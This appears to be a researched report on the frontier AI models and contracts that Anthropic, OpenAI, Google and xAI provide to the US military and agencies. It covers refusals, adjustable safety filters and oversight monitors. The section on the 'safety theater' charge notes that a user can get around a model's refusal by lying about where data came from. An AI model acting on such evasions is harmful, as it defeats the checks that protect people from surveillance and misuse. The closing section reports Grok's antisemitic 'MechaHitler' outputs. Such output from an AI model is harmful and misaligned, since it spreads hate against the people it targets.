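Secrecy explains part of the lack of public information. The prompts that agencies care about could reveal what they are working on, and a list of what Claude Gov will and won't do might help a foreign intelligence service. But Anthropic could run both models on a public set of questions, such as the 519 in *ARMOR 2025*, and publish the two refusal rates without revealing any agency's work.

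### Whether Claude's constitution applies

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published that January, sets out the values and character the company wants Claude to have and is used in training, but it may not fully apply to Claude Gov. It is written for "mainline, general-access Claude models". Anthropic adds that it has some models for specialised uses that "don't fully fit this constitution", and that it will keep evaluating how to make them meet the document's core objectives.

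Anthropic does not name Claude Gov in that passage, though the model is an obvious candidate. When the document came out, a company spokesperson said that models deployed to the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution, and that Anthropic did not offer alternative constitutions for specialised customers at that time. These statements leave it unclear what written standard, if any, Anthropic used for Claude Gov. "Don't fully fit" could describe a model that follows nearly all of the document and departs from it only on classified material, or one with much larger differences.

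This matters for a military customer because an army is one of the few institutions that could attempt a coup. Under the constitution, Claude should not help anyone seize or keep power unconstitutionally, including through a coup. When asked about government users, the spokesperson pointed to the usage policy, which forbids undermining democratic processes. Customers promise to follow that policy, but a model trained on this part of the constitution might refuse to help even if a customer broke that promise. Anthropic has not said whether Claude Gov would refuse.

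### Other products with similar names

Two months after the announcement, the name seemed to spread to offices outside intelligence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic and the GSA announced an agreement in August 2025 to deliver "Claude Gov" to all three branches of government, including civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. Few court clerks work in classified environments, so this is hard to reconcile with the June announcement, in which Anthropic reserved Claude Gov for people who do.

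The agreement probably covered a different product, which the court called by the better-known name. When civilian agencies cut off Anthropic's products in early 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to "Claude for Government", while the health department's notice referred to "enterprise Claude". In July 2025, Anthropic had listed the Claude Gov models separately from its accredited business product. In the complaint, it calls the GSA agreement its "OneGov" contract and refers only to "Anthropic services".

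This evidence does not show whether Claude for Government is the commercial model on approved computers or a version Anthropic adjusted in some way for civil servants. Anthropic's statements about fewer refusals and the court's findings about the monitor concern the national-security models, and may not apply to the product a civilian agency bought.

The court found that defence contractors also supply the government with goods and services that contain Claude or that they made with Anthropic's technology, but it did not say which version they use. A contractor that writes software for the Pentagon in its own offices could be using the ordinary commercial Claude, with its filters and general usage policy, even if the finished software runs on a classified network alongside Claude Gov.

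## OpenAI's government offerings and its classified agreement

OpenAI mostly provides the government with its ordinary models on secure computers. It has also offered "custom models for national security" but has disclosed almost nothing about them, and in February 2026 it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI has not described a retrained model in any of these cases the way Anthropic described Claude Gov.

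### Ordinary models on government computers

Microsoft put the first OpenAI model on an isolated government network. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the model was based on GPT-4 and ran in a cloud with no link to the internet, on a network that only the US government could reach. The project took 18 months, and the service went live on 2 May 2024. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, though the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it.

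William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said the model was static. Installed Claude models are also static. He explained the model's isolation at some length but did not mention retraining. The agencies therefore probably got GPT-4 with its usual refusals, although a model "based on" GPT-4 may have been adapted somewhat.

Buying through Microsoft could also change which policies applied. The Pentagon had access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which TechRadar says was not subject to the same policies as OpenAI's own products. OpenAI had a blanket ban on military use until 2024.

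In January 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov, which an agency installs in its own Microsoft cloud account. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), this makes it easier for the agency to meet security rules such as Impact Level 5. The model was GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and OpenAI's normal usage policies applied. Employees could tailor answers to their office's work without retraining the model by building "custom GPTs", which are assistants with their own standing instructions and files. OpenAI was still "evaluating" whether to extend the product to Microsoft's classified cloud.

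ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, has looser terms. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), published on 9 February, announced a "custom version of ChatGPT" for unclassified work, with safeguards in both the model and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses". Jeans and Seetharaman's *Exclusive-Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to remove many of its typical user restrictions, although some guardrails remained. It isn't clear which restrictions OpenAI removed. They were probably contract terms, since the Pentagon was asking for "all lawful uses" in its contracts, but OpenAI may have loosened filters too.

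Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February. In June an OpenAI official still expected it to open in early July, but it opened on 31 August. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) cites a former defence official who called this kind of preparation "arduous". DISA builds the environment, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and helps to secure government systems, looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

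Neither the Pentagon's press release on ChatGPT Mil nor a serving official's comments to Nextgov indicate that the model's weights were changed. The official said ChatGPT Mil was "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model", but was explaining why controlled information needs its own computing environment. The press release advertised "a familiar commercial experience".

Officials from both OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, but OpenAI has published no rule prohibiting combat use on the platform. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power to suit combat. The military sets some limits of its own. For example, Navy guidance bars staff from entering personally identifiable or protected health information, according to Military Times.

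### The custom models of June 2025

OpenAI's announcement of OpenAI for Government mentions custom models in only one line. OpenAI did not name a customer or a base model, or say what it would customise. A custom model could be one fine-tuned on intelligence reports, one that refuses fewer requests, or an ordinary model with a special system prompt and access to an agency's databases.

The same announcement mentions OpenAI models at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. The models were for scientific research and "national security readiness", but OpenAI did not call them custom.

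In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had held back from classified contracts because its safeguards were not ready, and that it had always been unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national-security work. If that is accurate, the custom models were probably not running on classified networks under an OpenAI contract in 2025, and they kept their main protections. Because the statement covers only "key" safeguards, it would still be true if OpenAI had made smaller changes, such as training a model to stop refusing documents marked secret, as Anthropic did.

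### The classified agreement

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the classified agreement late on Friday, 27 February 2026, hours after the government moved to exclude Anthropic. Earlier that month, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Jeans and Seetharaman that the GenAI.mil deal covered only unclassified work and that classified work would require a new or modified agreement. Tillipman, an associate dean for government procurement law at George Washington University, writes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that OpenAI and the government negotiated the new agreement in a few days.

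OpenAI published some of the clauses the next day and two more on 2 March, but not the full contract. The published text lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", within limits. OpenAI says the agreement protects three red lines, which it lists as simple prohibitions, although the clauses themselves come with conditions.

| OpenAI's red line | What the published clauses prohibit |
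|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | In February: "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. Added in March: intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same authorities |

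### Autonomous weapons

The weapons clause prohibits an OpenAI model from directing a weapon only if law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control of that weapon. Anthropic's Amodei attacked the reliance on Pentagon policy in a memo to his staff that leaked on 4 March. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he wrote that the policy on human involvement dated from the Biden administration and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, could change it unilaterally.

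OpenAI says such a change would make no difference, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording only partly supports this. The clause cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by number and date, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so the Pentagon could argue that it means whatever the policy is at the time.

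Outside lawyers and policy experts were sceptical too. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), a legal analysis, disputes that citing a directive locks in its current version. It also argues that the current directive allows autonomous weapons that "perform as intended", so freezing it would not amount to a ban. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the policies from changing (*OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, 2026). Tillipman was more cautious and wrote that the public can't assess how the freeze works without the full agreement.

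OpenAI's better argument is about how it delivers the model. The agreement allows only cloud deployment and excludes edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those on board a drone. OpenAI says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. That is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link, because it can't reach a model in a data centre.

It is less persuasive for decisions made before a weapon is launched. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets for the US campaign in Iran. An OpenAI model in the cloud could do the same under the published clauses, as long as a person made any decisions the rules reserved for people.

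Altman's summary of the principle was less strict than the red line. He said the agreement required "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* pointed out that a commander can take responsibility for a strike without having approved it beforehand.

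### Domestic surveillance and the March amendment

The February clauses protected Americans' "private information", which left out much of the data a government can buy. Data brokers sell location histories, browsing records and financial details. Jain told Nolan that US law allows agencies to buy such data in bulk, and that letting an AI analyse it could amount to mass surveillance. A contract that allowed all lawful uses would not prevent agencies from doing this.

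After a public backlash, Altman asked the Pentagon's Emil Michael to rework the text. He admitted that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new language prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring US persons and expressly covers "commercially acquired" personal information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the wording but not yet signed it.

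Jain made his objection before the amendment became public, and the amendment largely resolves it. An analyst who used an OpenAI model to follow a particular American through purchased location data would now be breaking the contract. The objection still applies to cases in which Americans are watched unintentionally.

Tillipman focused on the word "intentionally". If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the result included a detailed profile of an American, the Pentagon could call that a by-product of foreign intelligence work. Tillipman warned that the qualifier might "swallow the prohibition" because the published clauses do not define "domestic surveillance".

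The clauses also list Executive Order 12333 among the authorities that intelligence work must follow. The order lets agencies collect communications abroad, which can include Americans' messages picked up incidentally. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, cited the order when he wrote that the agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance". He was commenting on the February text, but the amendment does not mention incidental collection.

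Tillipman was also concerned about the amendment's opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws". It might simply reinforce the ban, or it might permit any surveillance the law allows. She thought the agreement's structure favoured the second reading, which would leave the Pentagon to interpret its own limits. The amendment's next sentence has a similar weakness, since it describes what "the Department understands" the limit to mean instead of prohibiting the conduct directly.

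OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the services. This exclusion would prevent many of the most worrying uses, but it does not appear in the clauses OpenAI has published. OpenAI's post says that serving those agencies would require "a new agreement", but Axios quoted Altman as speaking of "a follow-on modification" to the existing one, which would presumably be easier to arrange.

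Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company's head of national security partnerships had told him the contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs intelligence gathering and covert action. Title 10 generally governs military operations. The Defense Intelligence Agency works under both, and Nolan reports that legal scholars find the two increasingly hard to tell apart. Jain said the exclusion would narrow what the Pentagon could do with the system but "doesn't solve the problem".

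OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman replied that the surveillance or the strike would already have happened by then. She also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed its contract type, which affects how the parties would settle a dispute and whether OpenAI could stop work during one.

### The "safety theater" charge

Because so much of its wording is open to interpretation, the agreement depends heavily on what OpenAI can block or detect by technical means. Tillipman thought these technical controls might be the most meaningful protection, because they could stop a forbidden use as it happened.

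OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, its term for the layers of technical safeguards around a deployment, including the classifiers it runs. It also promises not to supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, which might attempt almost anything a user asked. Under this promise, OpenAI could still supply a model it had fine-tuned to refuse somewhat less.

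OpenAI's security-cleared engineers will help the government use the system, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". The company has not explained what that phrase means. It could mean that a researcher reviews suspicious requests soon after they arrive, or that one attends a monthly meeting about problems with the model. The researchers almost certainly will not approve individual operations, since Altman told staff at a meeting that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

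In the leaked memo, Amodei wrote that safeguards of this kind were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. His main argument was that a model lacks the information needed to enforce the limits, such as whether a person will review its answer before anyone acts on it, whether the records it is given describe Americans or foreigners, and whether customers gave their data willingly or a broker sold it. A user can often get around a refusal by lying about where the data came from.

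This is a strong argument against relying on the model or on a filter that reads one prompt at a time. Without labels, tables of phone locations from Ohio and Iran may differ only in their coordinates, which someone could also disguise. It is a weaker argument against relying on people who can look into how an office uses the system. Cleared OpenAI staff could notice thousands of similar requests and ask about them, if the Pentagon gave them enough access.

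Amodei's percentages are a rival's rough impression, and Fortune (2026) reported that he later apologised for the memo. The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026) dates his message to the Friday of the deal, before OpenAI had published any clauses. Some of his scorn was aimed at a classifier that Palantir had offered both companies. A person familiar with OpenAI's plans said the company was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon business, so the flaws of that product are weak evidence about OpenAI's own.

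OpenAI had already defended the agreement in its post of 28 February, citing its layered safeguards and its control of the cloud deployment. It also claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

The blogger thezvi disputed that comparison in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, writing that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. But the district court later found that Claude Gov's monitor only records scores. If OpenAI's safeguards work as it has described, its claim looks stronger on this point than thezvi allowed.

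OpenAI had not settled all of the safeguards when it made its claim about them. On 4 March, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national-security policy, said their terms "are still being negotiated". According to The Decoder, the parties had set aside three months to work out the technical mechanisms and the situations in which the Pentagon would use the models. OpenAI's published account dates from 2 March and does not include the outcome of the negotiations.

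Two of the agreement's terms may also conflict. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI may run whatever filters it thinks best. If a filter blocks a lawful request, the published clauses do not establish who prevails. Tillipman expected the Pentagon to insist on its request, because a January memo from Hegseth told the department to use models without policy constraints that might limit lawful military work. Altman also seemed to expect disputes, telling employees he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

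### What reached the classified networks

OpenAI's account of the agreement refers to "advanced AI systems" but does not name a model. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology firms, including OpenAI, to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, which explains why it is missing from DISA's scale.

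The announcement included no timeline for making the models available. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalising details, but did not say which. At the end of August, Military Times wrote that the Pentagon was still developing and testing the AI for classified networks.

It is therefore uncertain whether anyone was using an OpenAI model for real classified work under the agreement by then. The Pentagon may have started without announcing it, as it did with Claude Gov. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has described a model for these networks as retrained. OpenAI's promises about safety training would hold for both its ordinary commercial model and a version fine-tuned for military users.

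## Gemini for Government and the agreement to adjust safety filters

Gemini was the only frontier model on GenAI.mil for almost nine months, until ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined at the end of August 2026. Google and the Pentagon presented Gemini as a commercial product on secure computers. In April 2026, Google extended its Pentagon contract to classified work and, according to a press report, agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

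### The product sold from 2025

Google launched Gemini for Government on 21 August 2025 through an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA (2025) gave the price as $0.47 per agency, in an offer valid through 2026. The offer included image and video generation, a search tool for the agency's own data, the research assistant NotebookLM, ready-made agents and a way for staff to build their own. Google was presumably hoping for later business, since the price would not cover much computing.

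*Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* (Dahut, 2025), written by the head of Google's public-sector business, describes access controls and security certificates in some detail but does not mention a retrained model.

Dahut does say that agencies can pair the product with Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers, to "tune or ground" models. Tuning changes the model by fine-tuning it on the customer's own examples, while grounding connects its answers to chosen sources and leaves its weights alone. An agency that tuned Gemini on its own reports would have a model that behaved differently from the commercial one. The tuned model might also refuse more or less often, even if the agency only wanted better summaries. Dahut does not say whether any agency planned to do this.

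When Gemini for Government arrived on GenAI.mil that December, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Pentagon staff would get "the same advanced AI that businesses use every day". This is the clearest public evidence that it was the ordinary commercial model. Google Cloud suggested mostly routine uses, such as summarising policy handbooks and drawing up compliance checklists, but it also suggested writing risk assessments for operational planning.

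Google Cloud also promised never to train its "public models" on the Pentagon's data. That wording would allow Google to train a private model on it. This is plausible because the July 2025 awards to Google and its three competitors all provide for a two-way exchange of data, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). But neither Google nor the Pentagon has described such a model.

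*Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) named only one special feature of the product, its approval for controlled unclassified information. The War Department added that the tool checks its answers against Google Search, which affects what the model can look up but not how Google trained it.

The version numbers also suggest that the Pentagon uses the ordinary model, because they match Google's commercial releases. In April 2026, the Pentagon said it was adding "Gemini for Government 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash" to its AI portal (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). Google could have fine-tuned each release separately for the Pentagon, but installing the commercial models as they came out would have been simpler, and Google Cloud had promised "timely and seamless integration" of new ones.

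One message suggests, however, that Google may have made the model itself less likely to refuse. In February 2026, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told colleagues that Google had "apparently" accepted all lawful purposes for unclassified Pentagon work and had "removed some model-level restrictions". He reproduces the message in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay he published after resigning. Turner was citing press coverage and did not claim to know about the change from his own work. The phrase may also not be exact, since a reporter could easily use "model-level" for a filter attached to the model.

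### The April 2026 amendment

Google and the Pentagon signed the classified agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday, 27 April 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The Information reported the terms the next day, citing one unnamed person. Nearly everything publicly known about the contract's wording comes from that report.

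The Information described four terms:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Google must help adjust its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request.
- Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, are purposes the system "should not be used for" unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google gets no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions by the government.

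Google confirmed the agreement but not most of these terms. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its contract with the Pentagon and that the deal included access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. A Pentagon official separately confirmed that the agreement covers classified work.

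Google called the contract an extension of one from November, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The earlier contract was probably the agreement that put Gemini on GenAI.mil that December, rather than the $200 million award of July 2025.

The clause on lawful use has the best support. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source familiar with the agreement who confirmed the "all lawful use" wording, and GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* attributes nearly identical wording to "people with knowledge of the deal". The duty to adjust filters, which matters more to how the model behaves, has no such confirmation.

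| Point | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The agreement covers classified work | Google and a Pentagon official |
| It amends an earlier contract and provides API access | Google |
| Any lawful use | The Information's source, a source cited by Axios, and people cited by GigaLaw |
| Help with adjusting filters | The Information's source |
| "Should not be used for" | The Information's source; Google has endorsed the principle but not confirmed the clause |
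| No veto over lawful operations | The Information's source |

Turner repeated the terms on filters and the veto in a public post, but he was probably relying on the same report as everyone else rather than inside knowledge. He says he learned of the deal through a group chat and that Google never announced it internally.

Google has not publicly denied any of the four terms, and its statements are consistent with them, so The Information's account is probably right in substance. However, the few quoted phrases don't reveal what definitions or exceptions the rest of the contract contains.

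Later disclosures have not settled the matter either. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, but by September the government had not released Google's papers on classified work. The Google documents he received have no section on oversight of the system, though the unreleased papers could contain one. OpenAI's February amendment has such a section, but it is entirely redacted. Google did not answer Biddle's questions. In July, the Democratic senator Warren (2026) complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" for its agreements with Google and seven other firms.

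The wording on weapons and surveillance may have become weaker during the talks. *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026) relayed mid-April reports that Google had proposed to bar domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons "without a human in the loop", which usually means a person takes part in each decision. The later wording, "appropriate human oversight and control", is looser. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, also argues that "should not" does not bind the Pentagon at all. The comparison is uncertain because the April reports paraphrased Google's proposal instead of quoting it.

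### What adjusting a filter could change

Loosening a filter would leave Gemini's trained refusals in place. If an intelligence analyst asks how a captured bomb works, a filter for dangerous content might block a useful answer. Turning the filter off would let the analyst see whatever Gemini produced, but Gemini might still decline to explain the bomb.

Neither Google nor the Pentagon has disclosed any adjustments made under the agreement. The clause might cover filters that a customer cannot change alone, or practical help with the controls on a classified network, but both explanations are inferences.

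Google's share of the work of adjusting safety filters would depend partly on where Gemini runs. In May 2025, Google Cloud said customers could use Gemini on its Distributed Cloud at the Impact Level 6 and top secret levels, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The authorised equipment included an air-gapped appliance, a machine with no connection to outside networks. Google could not change a filter on that machine remotely, so someone would have to install the new settings on site.

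Google has not said which arrangement the Pentagon uses. In a Reuters report carried by CGTN, a Google spokesperson defended "providing API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure". The word "including" implies that the models may also run on other infrastructure. If they do, Google may see as little of the Pentagon's prompts as Anthropic does.

The same statement is the best evidence on the classified model's weights. Its phrase "commercial models" suggests that Google supplied the ordinary Gemini and that any changes would be in the filters around it. An unnamed DeepMind researcher similarly told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google offers "general-purpose models" that it has not specifically trained or evaluated for uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The researcher meant this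 as a warning. Removing the filters from a model that nobody has tested for a task takes away one protection, and users still have no assurance that the answers are good.

In Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, Bullock argues that Google's reported agreement to adjust safety filters "appears to obligate Google to remove any technical safeguards" that keep the Pentagon from pursuing a lawful purpose. OpenAI, by contrast, claims "full discretion" over its safeguards.

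Schoon's *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’* quotes milder wording from The Information. That wording obliges Google to "assist in adjusting" its settings and filters. Adjusting could mean tightening, for instance if the Pentagon wanted a stricter filter to keep staff from sharing personal data. But Bullock is probably right about the main effect, because a customer allowed every lawful use would mostly ask for help when a safeguard blocked something it wanted to do.

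It is less clear that the duty extends to retraining. The phrase "AI safety settings" is vague, so the Pentagon could argue that it covers the model's learned refusals. Google could answer that a setting is something an operator can switch, and that learned refusals are not. Two documents that Biddle obtained indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise such refusals, though the Pentagon and OpenAI both said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision.

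### The employee protest

On the day of the signing, more than 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. Their main argument was that on classified projects, Google's representatives cannot find out how the military uses the technology. They wrote that the only way to guarantee that Google had no part in serious harm was "to reject any classified workloads".

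This objection would hold even if the contract had stricter wording, because a company that cannot see how a customer uses its model will not know when the customer breaks a promise. But the letter's remedy is drastic because it would also rule out classified work that few signatories would mind, such as translating documents or finding flaws in software.

Google said publicly that it was "proud" to be one of many companies supporting national security, and repeated that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It did not address the employees' point about classified work, and it told staff even less. Transformer reports that the closest thing to an announcement was a note in an internal newsletter, in which Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, supported an industry "consensus" on lawful use but did not mention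 a deal. Google later told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, according to Nolan.

The letter gathered about a thousand signatures by early May, but Google did not change course. In 2018, about 4,000 employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let that contract lapse. It then pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but dropped the pledge in February 2025. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that Google had since closed many of the internal channels they used to organise.

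Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. When the terms came out, he called them "shameful" because Google could not veto uses, had agreed to adjust its filters on request and had settled for "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

Turner's essay also describes a 25-page alternative he had written. It would have set up a seven-member body to review government contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud business. The body could only advise, and could delay a deal by at most ten days, but if Google's leaders overrode it, the company's AI staff would learn of it from a yearly report. Turner took the proposal to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who referred it to two senior policy employees. As far as Turner knows, they never evaluated it.

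The essay is one participant's account, and Google may have had reasons for its decision that he did not hear. He acknowledges that he does not know what happened to his proposal. He reports that the Pentagon had given all its AI contractors until early July to accept "any lawful use". The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing, so holding out for a review body would have been risky for Google.

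Turner left Google over the agreement, and others followed. A Google director resigned in June, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). Two more DeepMind employees, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not sufficient for using AI safely in classified settings. According to EconoTimes, Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles.

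### The drone-swarm contest

Google's internal review sometimes stops military work. On 11 February 2026, the company told the government that it was leaving a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that turns spoken commands into instructions for autonomous drone swarms. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* relays a Bloomberg report on the decision. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review.

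The records do not prove that ethics was Google's only reason for withdrawing from the drone-control contest in February, and a shortage of engineers may also have contributed. Yet ten weeks later, Google reportedly accepted a contract that only discourages the use of Gemini in autonomous weapons.

Turner welcomed the withdrawal but argued that such a review cannot assess uses under the classified agreement. Reviewers could judge the drone contest because the Pentagon had announced what it wanted to build. Under a contract for any lawful purpose, the Pentagon can choose a use after signing and has no evident duty to tell Google. Google's only hint might be a request to loosen a filter, which the Pentagon could make without explaining the operation behind it.

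## Grok for Government

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised the government more customisation than Google did, but it has disclosed almost nothing about how it has changed Grok. The company launched its government products in July 2025, days after it had apologised for antisemitic posts by Grok. Officials at several agencies have warned about the model's safety since then.

### What xAI promised

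In its July 2025 announcement, xAI offered agencies its commercial products, including Grok 4, its most advanced model at the time. It also listed some things that it would provide only to government customers:

- "custom models for national security and critical science applications", for specific customers;
- engineers with security clearances;
- custom applications for health care, science and national security;
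- models that would "soon" be available in classified environments.

The applications would be software built around a model, so xAI could supply them without changing Grok's weights. A custom model might have new weights, but xAI did not explain how it would train one, whether the model would refuse fewer requests than the commercial Grok, what filters the model would have or who would test it.

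xAI went a little further that December. In xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), the company announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil at Impact Level 5, and that it would supply "a family of government-optimized foundation models" for classified operations. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. This is xAI's strongest hint that the classified Grok would have different weights, since optimising a foundation model sounds like more than writing a new system prompt. But xAI may only have meant a version that runs efficiently on government computers. It again disclosed nothing about training, refusals, filters or testing.

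xAI also promised Pentagon users "real-time global insights" from X, Musk's social network. Like Gemini's link to Google Search, this would not alter the model's weights. An analyst could follow an event as witnesses post about it, but a foreign government could also post false reports in the hope that Grok would repeat them.

| Promise | When xAI made it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Custom models for specific customers | July 2025 | xAI named no model or customer in its announcements |
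| Engineers with clearances | July 2025 | xAI gave no numbers or duties in its announcements |
| Grok on classified networks | July 2025 | Agreement in February 2026; a Pentagon official described military users' experience of Grok in September |
| Grok on GenAI.mil | December 2025 | Opened on 31 August 2026 |
| "Government-optimized" models for classified work | December 2025 | Unclear whether the Grok in military use is one of them |

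According to The Deep Dive's *Defense Dept Chooses Musk's xAI, Grok In Military AI*, the Pentagon had aimed to put Grok on GenAI.mil in early 2026, so it opened about half a year late. In its press release, the Department of War described customisable workspaces, reusable "playbooks" that store an office's methods, and reasoning modes called Auto, Fast and Expert. It suggested using Grok for market research and supply-chain management. The Pentagon did not identify the version of Grok, mention the link to X or describe any safeguards beyond the accreditation for controlled unclassified information.

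DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* describes the product as a Grok model "tailored for federal use" but gives no details of the tailoring. Spokespeople for xAI and SpaceX did not respond to the outlet's questions, while a person familiar with OpenAI's work told it which GPT model ChatGPT Mil was running.

The supplier's name changed during 2026. xAI had merged with SpaceX by late February, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's xAI Tools Under Fire From US Government*, though the press and the Pentagon were still calling it xAI that month. The Pentagon listed the supplier as SpaceX on 1 May and called the product "Starshield AI's Grok for Government" at the August launch. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* (2026) called the company SpaceXAI. The product's name had varied from the start. xAI's website used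 "xAI for Government", but the company's launch post on X, which Engadget's *xAI starts offering Grok to US government agencies* reproduces, used "Grok for Government".

### The classified agreement

xAI reached its classified agreement a few days before OpenAI did. A defence official confirmed the deal to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), which reported on 23 February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. xAI did not respond to Axios.

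The Department of War's 1 May press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX among the eight companies whose AI the Pentagon would put on its secret and more highly classified networks "for lawful operational use". It is unclear whether this replaced or extended xAI's February agreement. In a July letter to Defence Secretary Hegseth, Warren (2026) asked how the February wording differed from what the eight companies had accepted. She wrote that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard.

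The main questions about Grok's terms remain open. OpenAI's agreement also allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI published clauses that set some limits on surveillance and weapons. xAI's contract may contain similar limits or none. Neither of xAI's 2025 announcements referred to a usage policy, whereas OpenAI said at its government launch that every use must follow its policies. It is also not known whether xAI can run its own filters on the classified network, as OpenAI says it can, or must adjust them at the Pentagon's request, as Google reportedly must.

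### The antisemitic outputs of July 2025

In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and recommended a second Holocaust to neo-Nazi accounts, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (*Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*, 2025). FedScoop noted that xAI formally apologised, then announced its government products within days. Katie Miller, an xAI employee, promoted Grok as the "only truth-seeking AI available to the US Government". The Pentagon told Fortune (2025) that it was "excited to work" with xAI and the other contract winners.

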